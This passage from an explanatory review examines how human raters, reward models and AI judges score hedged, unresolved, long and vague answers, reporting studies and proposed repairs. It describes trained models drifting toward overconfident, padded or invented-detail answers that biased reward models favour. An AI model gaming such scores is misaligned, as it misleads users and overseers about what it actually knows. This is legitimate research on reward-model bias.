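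After removing participants who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers had 46 people in each. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video. The analysis also included only answers in which participants had extremely high confidence. The result is reasonable evidence that beliefs about ability can shift preferences, at least when researchers push those beliefs in opposite directions.

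It isn't obvious how this would apply to chatbots. A rater who thinks a model makes many mistakes might welcome a hedge, much as the participants who saw the crash welcomed careful driving. The same rater might distrust "nobody knows", since a weak model could miss an answer that experts have. A rater with a high opinion of the model might believe the statement, or might suspect that the model could have found an answer if it had tried. An experiment with language models would have to measure reactions to hedges and unresolved answers separately.

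Dandekar and colleagues also describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but if raters reward that choice and the trained car drives clumsily, it may go over the edge. Raters should therefore take into account what the model will be able to do after training. In a small simulation, an agent that often moved at random averaged a score of −8.45 when the simulated rater assumed it would move perfectly, and −7.36 when the rater assumed the right amount of randomness.

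By the same reasoning, preferring a correct definite answer can be a mistake. Suppose a model gives the right birthday for an obscure councillor, and the rater checks it and chooses it over "I don't know". The label is accurate for that pair, but if the model gets most such birthdays wrong, training on the label may encourage it to guess the others too. This problem affects "I don't know" more than "nobody knows", because a truly open question has no correct answer for the rater to reward.

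### Judging a response by what happens next

Clarifying questions are at a similar disadvantage to unresolved answers because they don't give the user an answer right away. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why models seldom ask them. Raters usually compare replies without seeing the rest of the conversation, and may prefer one that assumes a meaning and looks complete. If a user asks about "football", a model may assume they mean soccer or American football without checking. The researchers propose letting raters answer the clarifying question and see the model's next reply before they choose.

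They tested the idea with simulated users in place of human raters. For each question, they created one simulated user for each different answer that human annotators had found. A model wrote six clarifying questions, the simulated users replied, and a second model gave each user a final answer. The researchers gave the better label to clarifying questions that led more users to the answer they expected. For comparison, they labeled the same clarifying questions with an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million preferences over single replies. They then trained models on each set of labels with DPO and tested them on 1,960 questions. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the final answers match the ones users expected.

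| Model | Before preference training | Labels from a single reply | Labels from the continued conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma (7B) | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Labels based on the continued conversation improved the score by 4.4 to 5.6 points over labels based on a single reply. Part of that gain may come from the simulation having the expected answers, which the reward model lacked. The comparison shows that looking ahead helps to pick the more useful of two clarifying questions. It provides little evidence about raters who reject clarifying questions, because no pair included any other kind of answer.

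In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let models choose between asking and answering directly. Training on the continued conversations made the Llama 2 model ask more often, and its score rose from 21.3 to 24.3. They compared the trained model with the same model before preference training, so it is unclear whether labels from single replies would have discouraged it from asking.

Some evidence suggests that people value clarifying questions when they can see the result. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) asked three people about each of 100 ambiguous questions whether they would rather answer a clarifying question and get one fitting answer, or get a list of answers covering every meaning. A majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the list in 33, with no majority in the other 8. But the alternative was a full list, which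 involves much less guessing about what the person meant than a single answer that might address the wrong meaning.

A rater who sees only one reply can also miss a benefit or drawback of an unresolved answer that appears later. But the benefit of a clarifying question appears when the user finally gets an answer, and an open question never reaches that point. Zhang and colleagues' method would even work against leaving the question open. With no correct answer to match, every response would score zero, and their rule for ties between asking and answering favors the direct answer.

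A longer conversation could still help if the rater asked both models "How do we know?" before choosing. The model that named Mozart would have to produce evidence, and the 1761 publication date would count against its answer. The model that said the composer is unknown could point to the same date and to the lack of any record. Their answers could show the rater which response the evidence supports, though they would not settle who wrote the tune. A model could still win by inventing convincing evidence, so the rater would also need to check sources.

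### OpenAI's written standard

Developers also publish standards for how their models should behave, which can guide the people or AI judges who compare responses. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. It also gives each rule a level of authority. A user preference implied by context can override a "guideline", the lowest level, but only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" rule.

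According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, while the rules against lying and factual errors were at user level. A user who asks for a quick, one-word answer may therefore override that guideline without meaning to, but the model still shouldn't make something up. If the question is open, "Unknown" would satisfy both the user and the rules. Under this standard, dropping a hedge is less serious than presenting an open question as settled, but a rater who sees both as failures to express uncertainty could easily treat them alike.

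OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The update gives uncertainty a clearer place among the document's main principles, but it also removes much of the detailed guidance on style, which leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies them.

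Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples in the spec have obvious answers and don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. Open questions can be difficult cases. If historians had a leading candidate for the composer of a piece but no proof, a model could reasonably name that person with a hedge, or say that the question is unsettled and mention the candidate. Unless raters know which answer the developer prefers, their labels will reflect their own taste for definite answers.

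## How reward models and AI judges score expressed doubt

If raters slightly dislike doubt, a reward model trained on their preferences could penalize it slightly, heavily or not at all. Researchers can measure any penalty by scoring the same answer with and without a hedge, and can test AI judges the same way. Almost all of these tests use hedges or numerical confidence ratings on questions that have a correct answer.

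### One early reward model, tested twice

Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, whose training data included the four datasets in their count of hedges. They paired questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" with 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain statements and hedges means that a rater would choose the plain statement more than 99% of the time. In the datasets, raters chose hedged text only 9% less often than plain text.

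The reward model seems to have turned a slight preference in the datasets into a near-certain rule, but the comparison is only suggestive. Zhou and colleagues describe the scored response as an expression such as "I think it's", so it may not have named a capital. Raters would rarely have compared fragments like that, and reward models can score text erratically when it is unlike their training data. Hedged texts in the datasets also differed in many other ways from the texts they were compared with, which would hide some of the hedge's effect, while the test changed only the wording. Finally, anyone can look up a capital, so a low score for "I'm not sure" may be reasonable here.

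The reward model scored answers with any comment about confidence below plain statements, and it scored expressions of doubt lowest. Even strengtheners scored more than three points below plain statements, so the scores don't suggest a simple preference for certainty either. By contrast, people who played the trivia game with Marvin relied on strengthened and plain answers about equally often.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same reward model with complete answers. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four collections of questions. When X was wrong, the plain version scored higher in 61% to 73% of cases across the collections. If the earlier test's gap of almost six points applied consistently to complete answers, the plain version would have scored higher nearly every time, so that test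 probably overstates the penalty for hedges in real answers.

This reward model is also poor at judging content. When Fein and colleagues gave it pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school math problems, it scored the correct one higher only 49.5% of the time. Newer reward models are much more accurate, but they penalize hedges more heavily.

### Right answers that lose because of a hedge

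Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model able to do a task should rank answers as follows:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

Under this ranking, a hedge may lower a correct answer's score, because a user who gets the right answer is better off without needless doubt. But it should never lower the score so much that a wrong answer scores higher. Between two versions of the same wrong answer, the hedged one should score higher because it at least warns the user.

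The researchers tested the OpenAssistant model and four newer ones against this ranking. The developer Skywork trained three of the newer models in the same way on different language models, and the fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The questions covered school math, academic subjects, factual knowledge and a mixture of reasoning tasks.

| Reward model | Wrong answers that scored higher with a hedge (range over the four collections) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer has a hedge (percentage points) |
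|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 27–39% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 |

Accuracy, meaning how often the correct answer outscores a wrong one, fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when only the correct answer was hedged. Skywork-Llama-8B ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, but on school math it scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. A language model trained on those scores would usually earn a higher reward for stating a wrong answer plainly than for hedging a correct one.

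Reward models also penalized the hedge where it would have been most appropriate. Fein and colleagues looked separately at questions on which a reward model had failed to recognize the correct answer. On these questions, the four newer models still scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged one in at least 79% of cases, except that AllenAI-Llama-8B did so in only 23.5% of cases on the factual questions. The 63% in the table also comes from this model. The penalty is therefore common among reward models but not unavoidable.

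These figures come from a single phrase, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and milder hedges may have a smaller effect. The phrase also makes the answer slightly longer, and the four newer models tended to give wordy solutions lower scores. A few extra words seem unlikely to explain such large losses, but a longer opening that expressed no doubt would have been a useful comparison.

### Confidence as a number

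In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept each answer the same and varied only the confidence rating after it. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, an earlier test of reward models that has a better and a worse response to each prompt. They added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10, then appended a random high rating (7 to 10) or a random low one (0 to 3) to each response.

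ArmoRM, a reward model for RLHF, scored the high-confidence version of a good response above the low-confidence version in 2,884 cases and below it in 89. That is reasonable for good responses, but ArmoRM also scored the high-confidence version higher for bad responses, by 2,598 cases to 374. When the researchers gave the good response a low confidence rating and the bad one a high rating, ArmoRM scored the good response higher in only 41% of pairs, down from 92% without any ratings.

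Leng and colleagues ran the same test on Tulu 2 DPO, a language model whose probabilities can serve as reward scores because of how DPO works. The ratings affected it less than they affected ArmoRM. It leaned the same way, by 1,780 to 1,205 for good responses and by almost as much, 1,755 to 1,222, for bad ones. Mismatched ratings reduced its share of correct choices from 75% to 64%.

A "bad" response in this test is only the worse of two and may contain no errors. One of them sensibly explains how to clean and polish a car, and a confidence of 8 would hardly mislead anyone. The researchers also note that preference datasets generally contain neither requests for confidence ratings nor responses with them. The reward models may therefore never have learned what the number means, and may treat a high rating as a good sign. This is still a problem for training a model to report its confidence,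 but it is weaker evidence of how the same reward models would score "I'm not sure" in ordinary text.

### Correcting the scores

Leng and colleagues tried two repairs during training with PPO, a common algorithm for the optimization step in RLHF. The first gives the reward model some extra training. They drew pairs from twelve public preference datasets, attached both a high and a low rating to each response, and minimized

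−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term shrinks as high confidence raises the score of a chosen response, and the second shrinks as high confidence lowers the score of a rejected one. Where the datasets included scores, the researchers kept only pairs in which one response was clearly better. When both responses reach the same correct answer by different methods, as often happens in math data, the second term would train the reward model to score a correct answer higher when it is stated with low confidence.

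They applied this repair to a reward model based on Llama 3. The model favored high confidence in 94% of rejected responses before the repair and 38% afterwards, but the share for chosen responses also fell, from 97% to 64%. Its ability to tell chosen from rejected responses without confidence ratings barely changed. The repair removed much of the general bias toward high ratings, but the model still often favored the wrong confidence level.

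The second repair leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. When a response includes a confidence rating, the researchers remove the rating and score the rest, which gives r̂. They then compare r̂ with r̄, a running average of recent scores, and compute an adjusted reward

r = r̂ + w · (r̂ − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w is 2. With this value of w, the formula simplifies to

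r = r̄ + 2s · (r̂ − r̄)

The confidence rating works like the size of a bet. Higher confidence raises the reward for a response that scores above the running average and lowers it for one that scores below. Suppose the running average is 1 and a response scores 2. The reward is 3 with full confidence, 2 with a confidence of 0.5, and 1 with no confidence. If the response scores 0, the reward is −1 with full confidence and 1 with no confidence.

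But the formula doesn't reward accurate confidence. The adjusted reward changes linearly with s, so an intermediate rating such as 7 out of 10 is never uniquely best, even if it matches the model's chances of being right. Expected reward is highest at complete confidence when the model's expected score is even slightly above average, and at no confidence when it is slightly below.

The running average also combines scores from different prompts, which aren't comparable, so answers to some kinds of question may fall below it however good they are. If the reward model scores "The composer is unknown" low, the adjustment would favor expressing low confidence in that answer, even when it is well established.

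Both repairs nevertheless improved calibration in the trained language models. Leng and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. When a Llama 3 model solved school math problems step by step, the error was 0.26 after ordinary PPO, 0.19 with the retrained reward model and 0.15 with the adjusted reward. Accuracy rose from 74% to 77% with the retrained reward model and to 76% with the adjusted reward. Scores on two tests of general conversation and problem solving stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. But when the same model had to answer math problems without showing steps, it got about one in nine right while its stated confidence was close to 100%, so the error stayed above 0.8 with either repair.

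A model can also have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 77% of the time and always reports 77% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. The researchers also estimated how likely a model was to give a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. On a test of common sense without step-by-step reasoning, the adjusted reward cut the Llama 3 model's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.05, but this second measure stayed at 58%. The model had become less confident overall without getting better at recognizing its mistakes. In every test of the two repairs, the second measure stayed below 70%.

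Adding the terms of the first repair to the DPO loss worked better in one case, a Mistral model doing step-by-step math. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.19, and the chance that a right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one rose from 53% to 72%. Further DPO training on the same pairs without the confidence terms reached only 0.35 and 60%, so the extra data alone don't explain the improvement.

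Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their own results are mixed, with calibration error rising in only 11 of 24 comparisons with the starting models. A biased reward model doesn't always make a language model's calibration noticeably worse, at least when researchers measure confidence as a number.

### Removing the hedge from the reward model's calculations

Fein and colleagues' repair works on hedges in words and requires no retraining. Before a reward model gives its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers collected these lists for hundreds of answers in hedged and plain versions, averaged each group, and subtracted the plain average from the hedged one. Scaled to a length of 1, the result is a direction, p, along which hedged answers differ from plain ones. They then removed that direction from every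 response before scoring it:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far the response lies along the hedge direction, and the subtraction sets that distance to zero. Everything at right angles to p stays the same, as a flat map leaves out a hill's height but keeps its location.

The method can work only if the reward model represents hedging in a fairly simple way, and it seems to. A simple classifier separated hedged from plain answers well or perfectly in all five reward models, but did little better than chance after the researchers removed a single direction.

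After the repair, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points, and in two reward models it raised accuracy slightly. The repaired models also responded to hedges more sensibly. They still usually scored the plain version higher when they could recognize the correct answer, but when they couldn't, they usually scored the hedged version higher, though not always on school math. The four newer models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by less than one point, so the repair did little harm to their general judgment.

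The effect also carried over to ordinary responses. Fein and colleagues found 257 cases on RewardBench 2 where the repair changed which response scored higher. An AI judge rated how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10. The responses that the original reward models scored higher averaged 2.40, and those that the repaired models scored higher averaged 3.29. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and both averages are low.

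Removing a direction can also discard useful information. In a separate test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the rating that scored highest matched the reward model's own accuracy. Removing the directions for these ratings raised the correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of each direction avoided this loss. A developer would therefore have to test how much of each direction to remove for each reward model.

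### Questions with no known answer

Fein and colleagues' ranking assumes that one answer is correct. It can still work for an open question if the statement that the question is open counts as the correct answer. For the "Twinkle, Twinkle" tune, the order from best to worst would be:

1. "The composer is unknown."
2. "I'm not sure, but I think the composer is unknown."
3. "I'm not sure, but I think it was Mozart."
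4. "Mozart composed it."

This order seems right, but if the answer key lists Mozart, the ranking puts the false statement first and treats the unresolved answer as wrong. "I don't know" has no obvious place in the ranking, because it gives neither a correct answer nor a wrong one.

The ranking also rewards lucky guesses about questions that experts settle later, such as the Unique Games Conjecture, because it doesn't depend on whether the model had grounds for its confidence.

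The repair may not help unresolved answers either. The direction it removes comes from a phrase about the speaker's own doubt, but "The composer is unknown" is a confident statement about the historical record. If reward models represent the two differently, the repair will leave any penalty on such statements in place. If they represent them alike, the repair would raise the scores of unresolved answers, even on questions with well-known answers. Fein and colleagues tested mostly on tasks with checkable answers and report no separate results for open questions. They could test this fairly easily by scoring true and false statements that a question is open, before and after the repair.

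### AI judges

An AI judge that penalizes hedges can bias preference labels against them even when no human rates the answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark for measuring this bias. The researchers took the hedges and strengtheners that chatbots used most often in Zhou and colleagues' study, had GPT-4o insert them into existing answers without changing the content, and checked the results by hand.

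EMBER has two parts. In the first, a judge is given a question, a reference answer and one of 2,000 chatbot answers, and must decide whether the chatbot's answer is correct. In the second, it is given one of 823 instructions with a correct and an incorrect response, and must pick the correct one. The judges were given each pair in both orders, because the order can affect their choice.

| Judge | Correct answers marked correct: plain | With a hedge | Correct response picked: both plain | Only the correct one hedged |
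|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

The first two columns of figures cover answers that GPT-4 wrote. For answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, a hedge lowered the share marked correct by 1 to 26 points. The researchers describe GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that favored answers with hedges or strengtheners. But their separate results for the two sets of questions show the usual penalty for hedges, and the figures for correct and incorrect answers seem to be swapped in their main table. The figures above combine the separate results.

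More capable judges were generally less sensitive to hedges, but GPT-4o rejected many hedged answers in the first part of the test. This is surprising because GPT-4o had the reference answer and only had to check whether each answer matched it. A hedge can be a useful warning when a judge can't tell whether an answer is correct, but it added no useful information here.

Some of the inserted hedges may have changed the meaning of the answers as well as their tone. About 10% of the hedges were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and another 4% were "I don't know". In one example, the answer says that it can't be definitive and then names a television character and the actor who plays him. A strict judge could treat this as a refusal to commit. Almost 7% were "seems unlikely", which could turn a correct answer into a denial if inserted in the wrong place. The benchmark therefore mixes mild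 hedges with phrases that come close to abstention.

Human judges did better on the same material. Nine people each checked 100 answers against the reference, three for each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both plain answers and answers with strengtheners, and 87.0% on hedged ones. With so few people, a difference of a few points could easily go unnoticed, but a drop as large as GPT-4o's would probably have shown up.

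This is consistent with the evidence that raters slightly disfavor hedges, because the tasks were different. These nine people only had to say whether an answer matched a reference answer. Raters who produce preference labels usually have no reference and choose the response they think is better. People can evidently ignore a hedge when the task is narrow enough, but the AI judges often didn't, even on this narrow task.

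The researchers also tested a more ordinary comparison, in which Llama 3 70B chose between responses from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo without knowing whether either was correct. It picked the GPT-4o response 58.6% of the time when neither had a hedge, and 22.8% when only the GPT-4o response had one. A developer who used such a judge to label preference pairs would mostly teach the model to leave hedges out. But the judge's choices weren't necessarily mistakes, because the researchers added hedges whether or not there was reason for doubt, and needless doubt makes a good response worse. A fairer test would hedge only the answers that were likely to be wrong.

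The researchers told the judges that expressions of confidence or doubt "may be deceiving", and in another test had them reason step by step before deciding. Both methods reduced the effect of hedges, but neither removed it.

The newest judge in EMBER is GPT-4o, from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the penalty in today's judges. EMBER also doesn't test grading by rubric, in which a judge checks a response against a list of written criteria. Under a rubric, the score of an answer that leaves the question open would depend heavily on the wording of the criteria. Every honest answer about the "Twinkle, Twinkle" tune would fail the criterion "names the composer", but a good one would meet the criterion "says that the composer is unknown and rules out Mozart".

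## Whether longer, fuller and vaguer answers score higher

An answer can look unfinished because it hedges, is short, covers few points, or never says anything definite. Answers that leave a question open can differ in length and coverage, so a bias toward longer or fuller answers could hurt some of them and help others.

| Answer about the "Twinkle, Twinkle" tune | Length | Coverage | Commitment |
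|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody knows." | Very short | One point | Firm claim that the question is open |
| "The composer is unknown. The tune was in print by 1761, when Mozart was about five, and his variations came some twenty years later." | Longer | Several points | Firm claims about the question and the evidence |
| "Mozart composed it." | Very short | One point | Firm claim, but false |
| "The melody reflects folk song, court music, the spread of printing and changing ideas about childhood." | Medium | Many points | Almost none |

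The answer about folk song and court music is vague rather than unresolved, because a reader could finish it without learning that the composer is unknown. "Nobody knows" covers much less, but it is a claim someone could check.

### Length bias and its overcorrection

Early reward models strongly favored long responses. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three kinds of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions, upvotes on a technical forum, and machine-generated comparisons of chatbot replies. The longer response was preferred in only 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs, respectively. But when the reward models scored eight responses to the same prompt, the correlations between score and length were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

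The language models trained on these scores wrote much longer responses. On the general questions, the average grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers compared responses of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting responses to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. The researchers acknowledge that these judges may also favor length, so the result doesn't show that the longer answers were better.

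Singhal and colleagues also looked at why a slight imbalance in the labels had such a large effect. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions, right or wrong, usually favored the longer response. Length is an easy pattern to learn, and an opening like "I'm not sure" should be too. That may help explain why reward models penalize hedges so much more than raters do, although this study didn't test hedges.

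Developers have since tried to remove the bias toward longer answers, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues tested this with school math problems, pairing a wrong solution of about 184 words with a correct one of either 171 or 477 words. A language model wrote the longer correct solution by padding the shorter one with explanation. A reward model that scored only correctness would choose the correct solution equally often at both lengths.

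| Reward model | Correct solution scores higher: short version | Long version | Long version, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older OpenAssistant model appeared to do well on the long solutions because it rewarded their length. When the researchers removed the direction that separates long from short solutions, as they had done for hedges, its accuracy fell to about chance. The four newer models had the opposite problem and lost 7 to 25 points when the correct solution was long. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage wordiness.

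On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of prompt, newer reward models' scores still rose with length, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. That comparison doesn't control for quality, and it mixes prompts that call for short answers with prompts that call for long ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) instead compared many responses to the same prompt. On general instructions, the correlations for the four newer models were between −0.06 and 0.13. Length therefore seems to have only a weak effect on their scores within a single prompt, at least outside math.

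The direction of any length bias in scoring unresolved answers therefore depends on the reward model. A reward model like OpenAssistant's would tend to score a paragraph on the evidence above "Mozart composed it", but also a paragraph about Mozart's genius above "Nobody knows". One that has learned to penalize padding might score the shorter answer higher in both cases. Explaining why a question is open isn't padding, but none of these tests included such an explanation, so they can't show whether reward models distinguish it from padding.

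### What a length penalty can do

Developers can also discourage long answers during training by subtracting points for every token. Lamparth and colleagues did this with a small Llama model, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and an adjusted reward of

r − λ · n / 100

where n is the number of tokens in the response and λ sets the size of the penalty. They trained the model four times at each of three settings: no penalty, λ = 4 and λ = 8.

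With the largest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed at about 61%, but accuracy on trivia questions with no options to choose from fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence in its trivia answers rose from 80% to 84%. Trivia accuracy and confidence changed little when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty appears to have caused both changes.

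Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedges, which add words and already get low scores from reward models. That is plausible, but they measured confidence as a number and did not count hedges or check whether the model abstained more often. The drop in accuracy is also uncertain, since there were only four runs and the 95% interval for the 41% figure is 29% to 52%.

The formula suggests that a length penalty would take more points from an answer that explains why a question is unresolved than from a hedge. When λ is 8, adding the roughly six tokens of "I'm not sure, but" lowers the score by about half a point, while adding a hundred tokens of evidence about the tune's origins would lower it by 8 points. The model could avoid most of that penalty by writing "Nobody knows", which is honest but gives the reader no way to check the claim, or by writing "Mozart composed it".

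### Longer explanations and readers' trust

People can also mistake length for reliability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They separately varied the confidence expressed in the answer (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of the explanation (long, short or none). Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while answers without an explanation were about nine words.

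Participants trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but they didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that they rated a right answer higher than a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing. The questions were hard, and most participants, like many raters, lacked specialized knowledge.

Saying "I am not sure" lowered participants' trust. An answer that explains at length why a question is open might therefore gain some trust from its length and lose some from expressing doubt. The experiment can't show how the two effects would balance, because every answer named a particular option or fact, and the longer "not sure" explanations often contained further expressions of doubt. Participants also judged whether answers were correct, not which of two they preferred, and a rater could trust a long answer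 more but still find it tedious.

Readers can accept a wrong answer even without an explanation to mislead them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw neither explanations nor sources agreed with a model's answer 78% of the time when it was wrong and 67% when it was right. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so these rates don't apply to questions in general. But a closed answer that matches a common misconception may have an advantage at any length.

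### Broad answers that commit to little

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests whether length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness raise an answer's score. It compares pairs of responses that were meant to differ in only one of these features. GPT-4o first rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite with the original, keeps the side effects of rewriting from influencing the result.

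One answer about the benefits of exercise is that it "reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk". The vague version is that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being". The vague version makes more claims but gives the reader less to use or check.

The researchers made 100 pairs for each of the five features and collected three human judgments of each pair. They compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data. Averaged over the features, the models' scores conflicted with the majority's choice on 39.4% of pairs. The scores matched people's choices fairly well for lists, but conflicted with them more than half the time for vagueness and jargon. The models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs.

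Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also disagreed with people most about length and vagueness, so the problem extends beyond reward models trained on one dataset.

In the vagueness comparison, the researchers judged the answer pairs themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers, because the questions were about research on language technology and needed specialist knowledge. This makes the human judgments less independent, since the researchers knew what the study was about and could probably recognize the vague version. Still, their preference for specific answers to technical questions is easy to defend, and they usually agreed with one another.

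Why the reward models favored the vague responses is less clear. The researchers asked GPT-4o to make the vague version touch briefly on many aspects of the topic and sound comprehensive, while the specific version covered one aspect in depth at about the same length. The pairs therefore differ in coverage as well as commitment. In the example the researchers print, only the vague response is laid out as a series of labeled points. The reward models scored the more structured response higher in 89.5% of the pairs that tested formatting, so layout may account for part of their apparent preference for vagueness.

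Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another reason: vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so raters may penalize them less. This is a conjecture, though it fits with Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters miss many factual errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that, in a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one response was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The reward models could have learned to favor structure and jargon from these labels.

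### Training on counterexamples

To fix this, the researchers added new preference pairs to the training data. They took existing pairs in which neither response was vague and had GPT-4o make the rejected response vague, leaving the chosen response unchanged. A reward model trained on these pairs gets repeated examples of vague responses being rejected. They did the same for the other four features.

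Average disagreement with people fell modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%, because the method worked well for only some features. Disagreement fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3 for length, and it rose by 4 or 5 points for formatting and agreement with the user. With 100 pairs per feature, the last three changes could all be due to chance. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so the extra training did not noticeably damage the models' general judgment.

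The new pairs don't isolate vagueness well, because the response made vague was already the rejected one. Pairing a specific and a vague version of the same response would teach the difference more directly. The extra training might also teach a reward model to treat a good survey of the evidence on an open question as vague, because it covers several points without settling the question. The researchers didn't test this, but a developer could by scoring detailed unresolved answers before and after the extra training.

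### Vagueness compared with stated doubt

If reward models favor vague answers and penalize hedges, they may reward a model for hiding its uncertainty instead of stating it. A model that can't identify the composer of a tune could score higher by writing about folk song and court music than by writing "I'm not sure".

The existing results don't establish how vague answers score relative to hedged ones, because they come from different reward models and different questions. Bharadwaj and colleagues used research questions and models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset. Fein and colleagues mostly used questions with a single correct answer, and their Skywork models were from a later generation. Neither study compared a vague answer with a hedged one.

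The inference would be sound if both results held for the same reward model on the same prompt. Scores are numbers, so if the vague answer scores above the specific one, and the specific one above its hedged version, the vague answer must also score above the hedged one. If a reward model put vague above specific on 61% of prompts and specific above hedged on 95% of them, both would be true on at least 56%, so the vague answer would beat the hedged one on most prompts. But the 61% comes from questions that invite a broad overview, and a vague answer might do much worse on a question that asks for one name.

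There is also evidence that reward models do not generally favor vague answers. Lamparth and colleagues describe an independent audit of Skywork-Llama-8B, in which researchers changed one attribute of a response at a time while keeping its length the same. The reward model gave higher scores to responses with invented supporting details or a made-up quotation from a named official, though an AI judge rated both kinds of response as worse. Invented details make a response more specific, but like a vague overview, they leave the reader unaware that information is missing. Reward models may be rewarding this appearance of completeness, but the audit did not test this explanation because it did not measure expressed confidence.

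## How far the penalty reaches the trained model

A low score for unresolved answers affects users only if a language model learns from it. In theory, optimization can greatly enlarge a small penalty. Researchers have mostly tested this indirectly, by measuring how confident models are on questions with known answers or how often they abstain, broadly defined. Few of their results concern answers that say nobody knows.

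### How training multiplies a small penalty

For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ π(y) · (r(y) − β · log[π(y) / π₀(y)])

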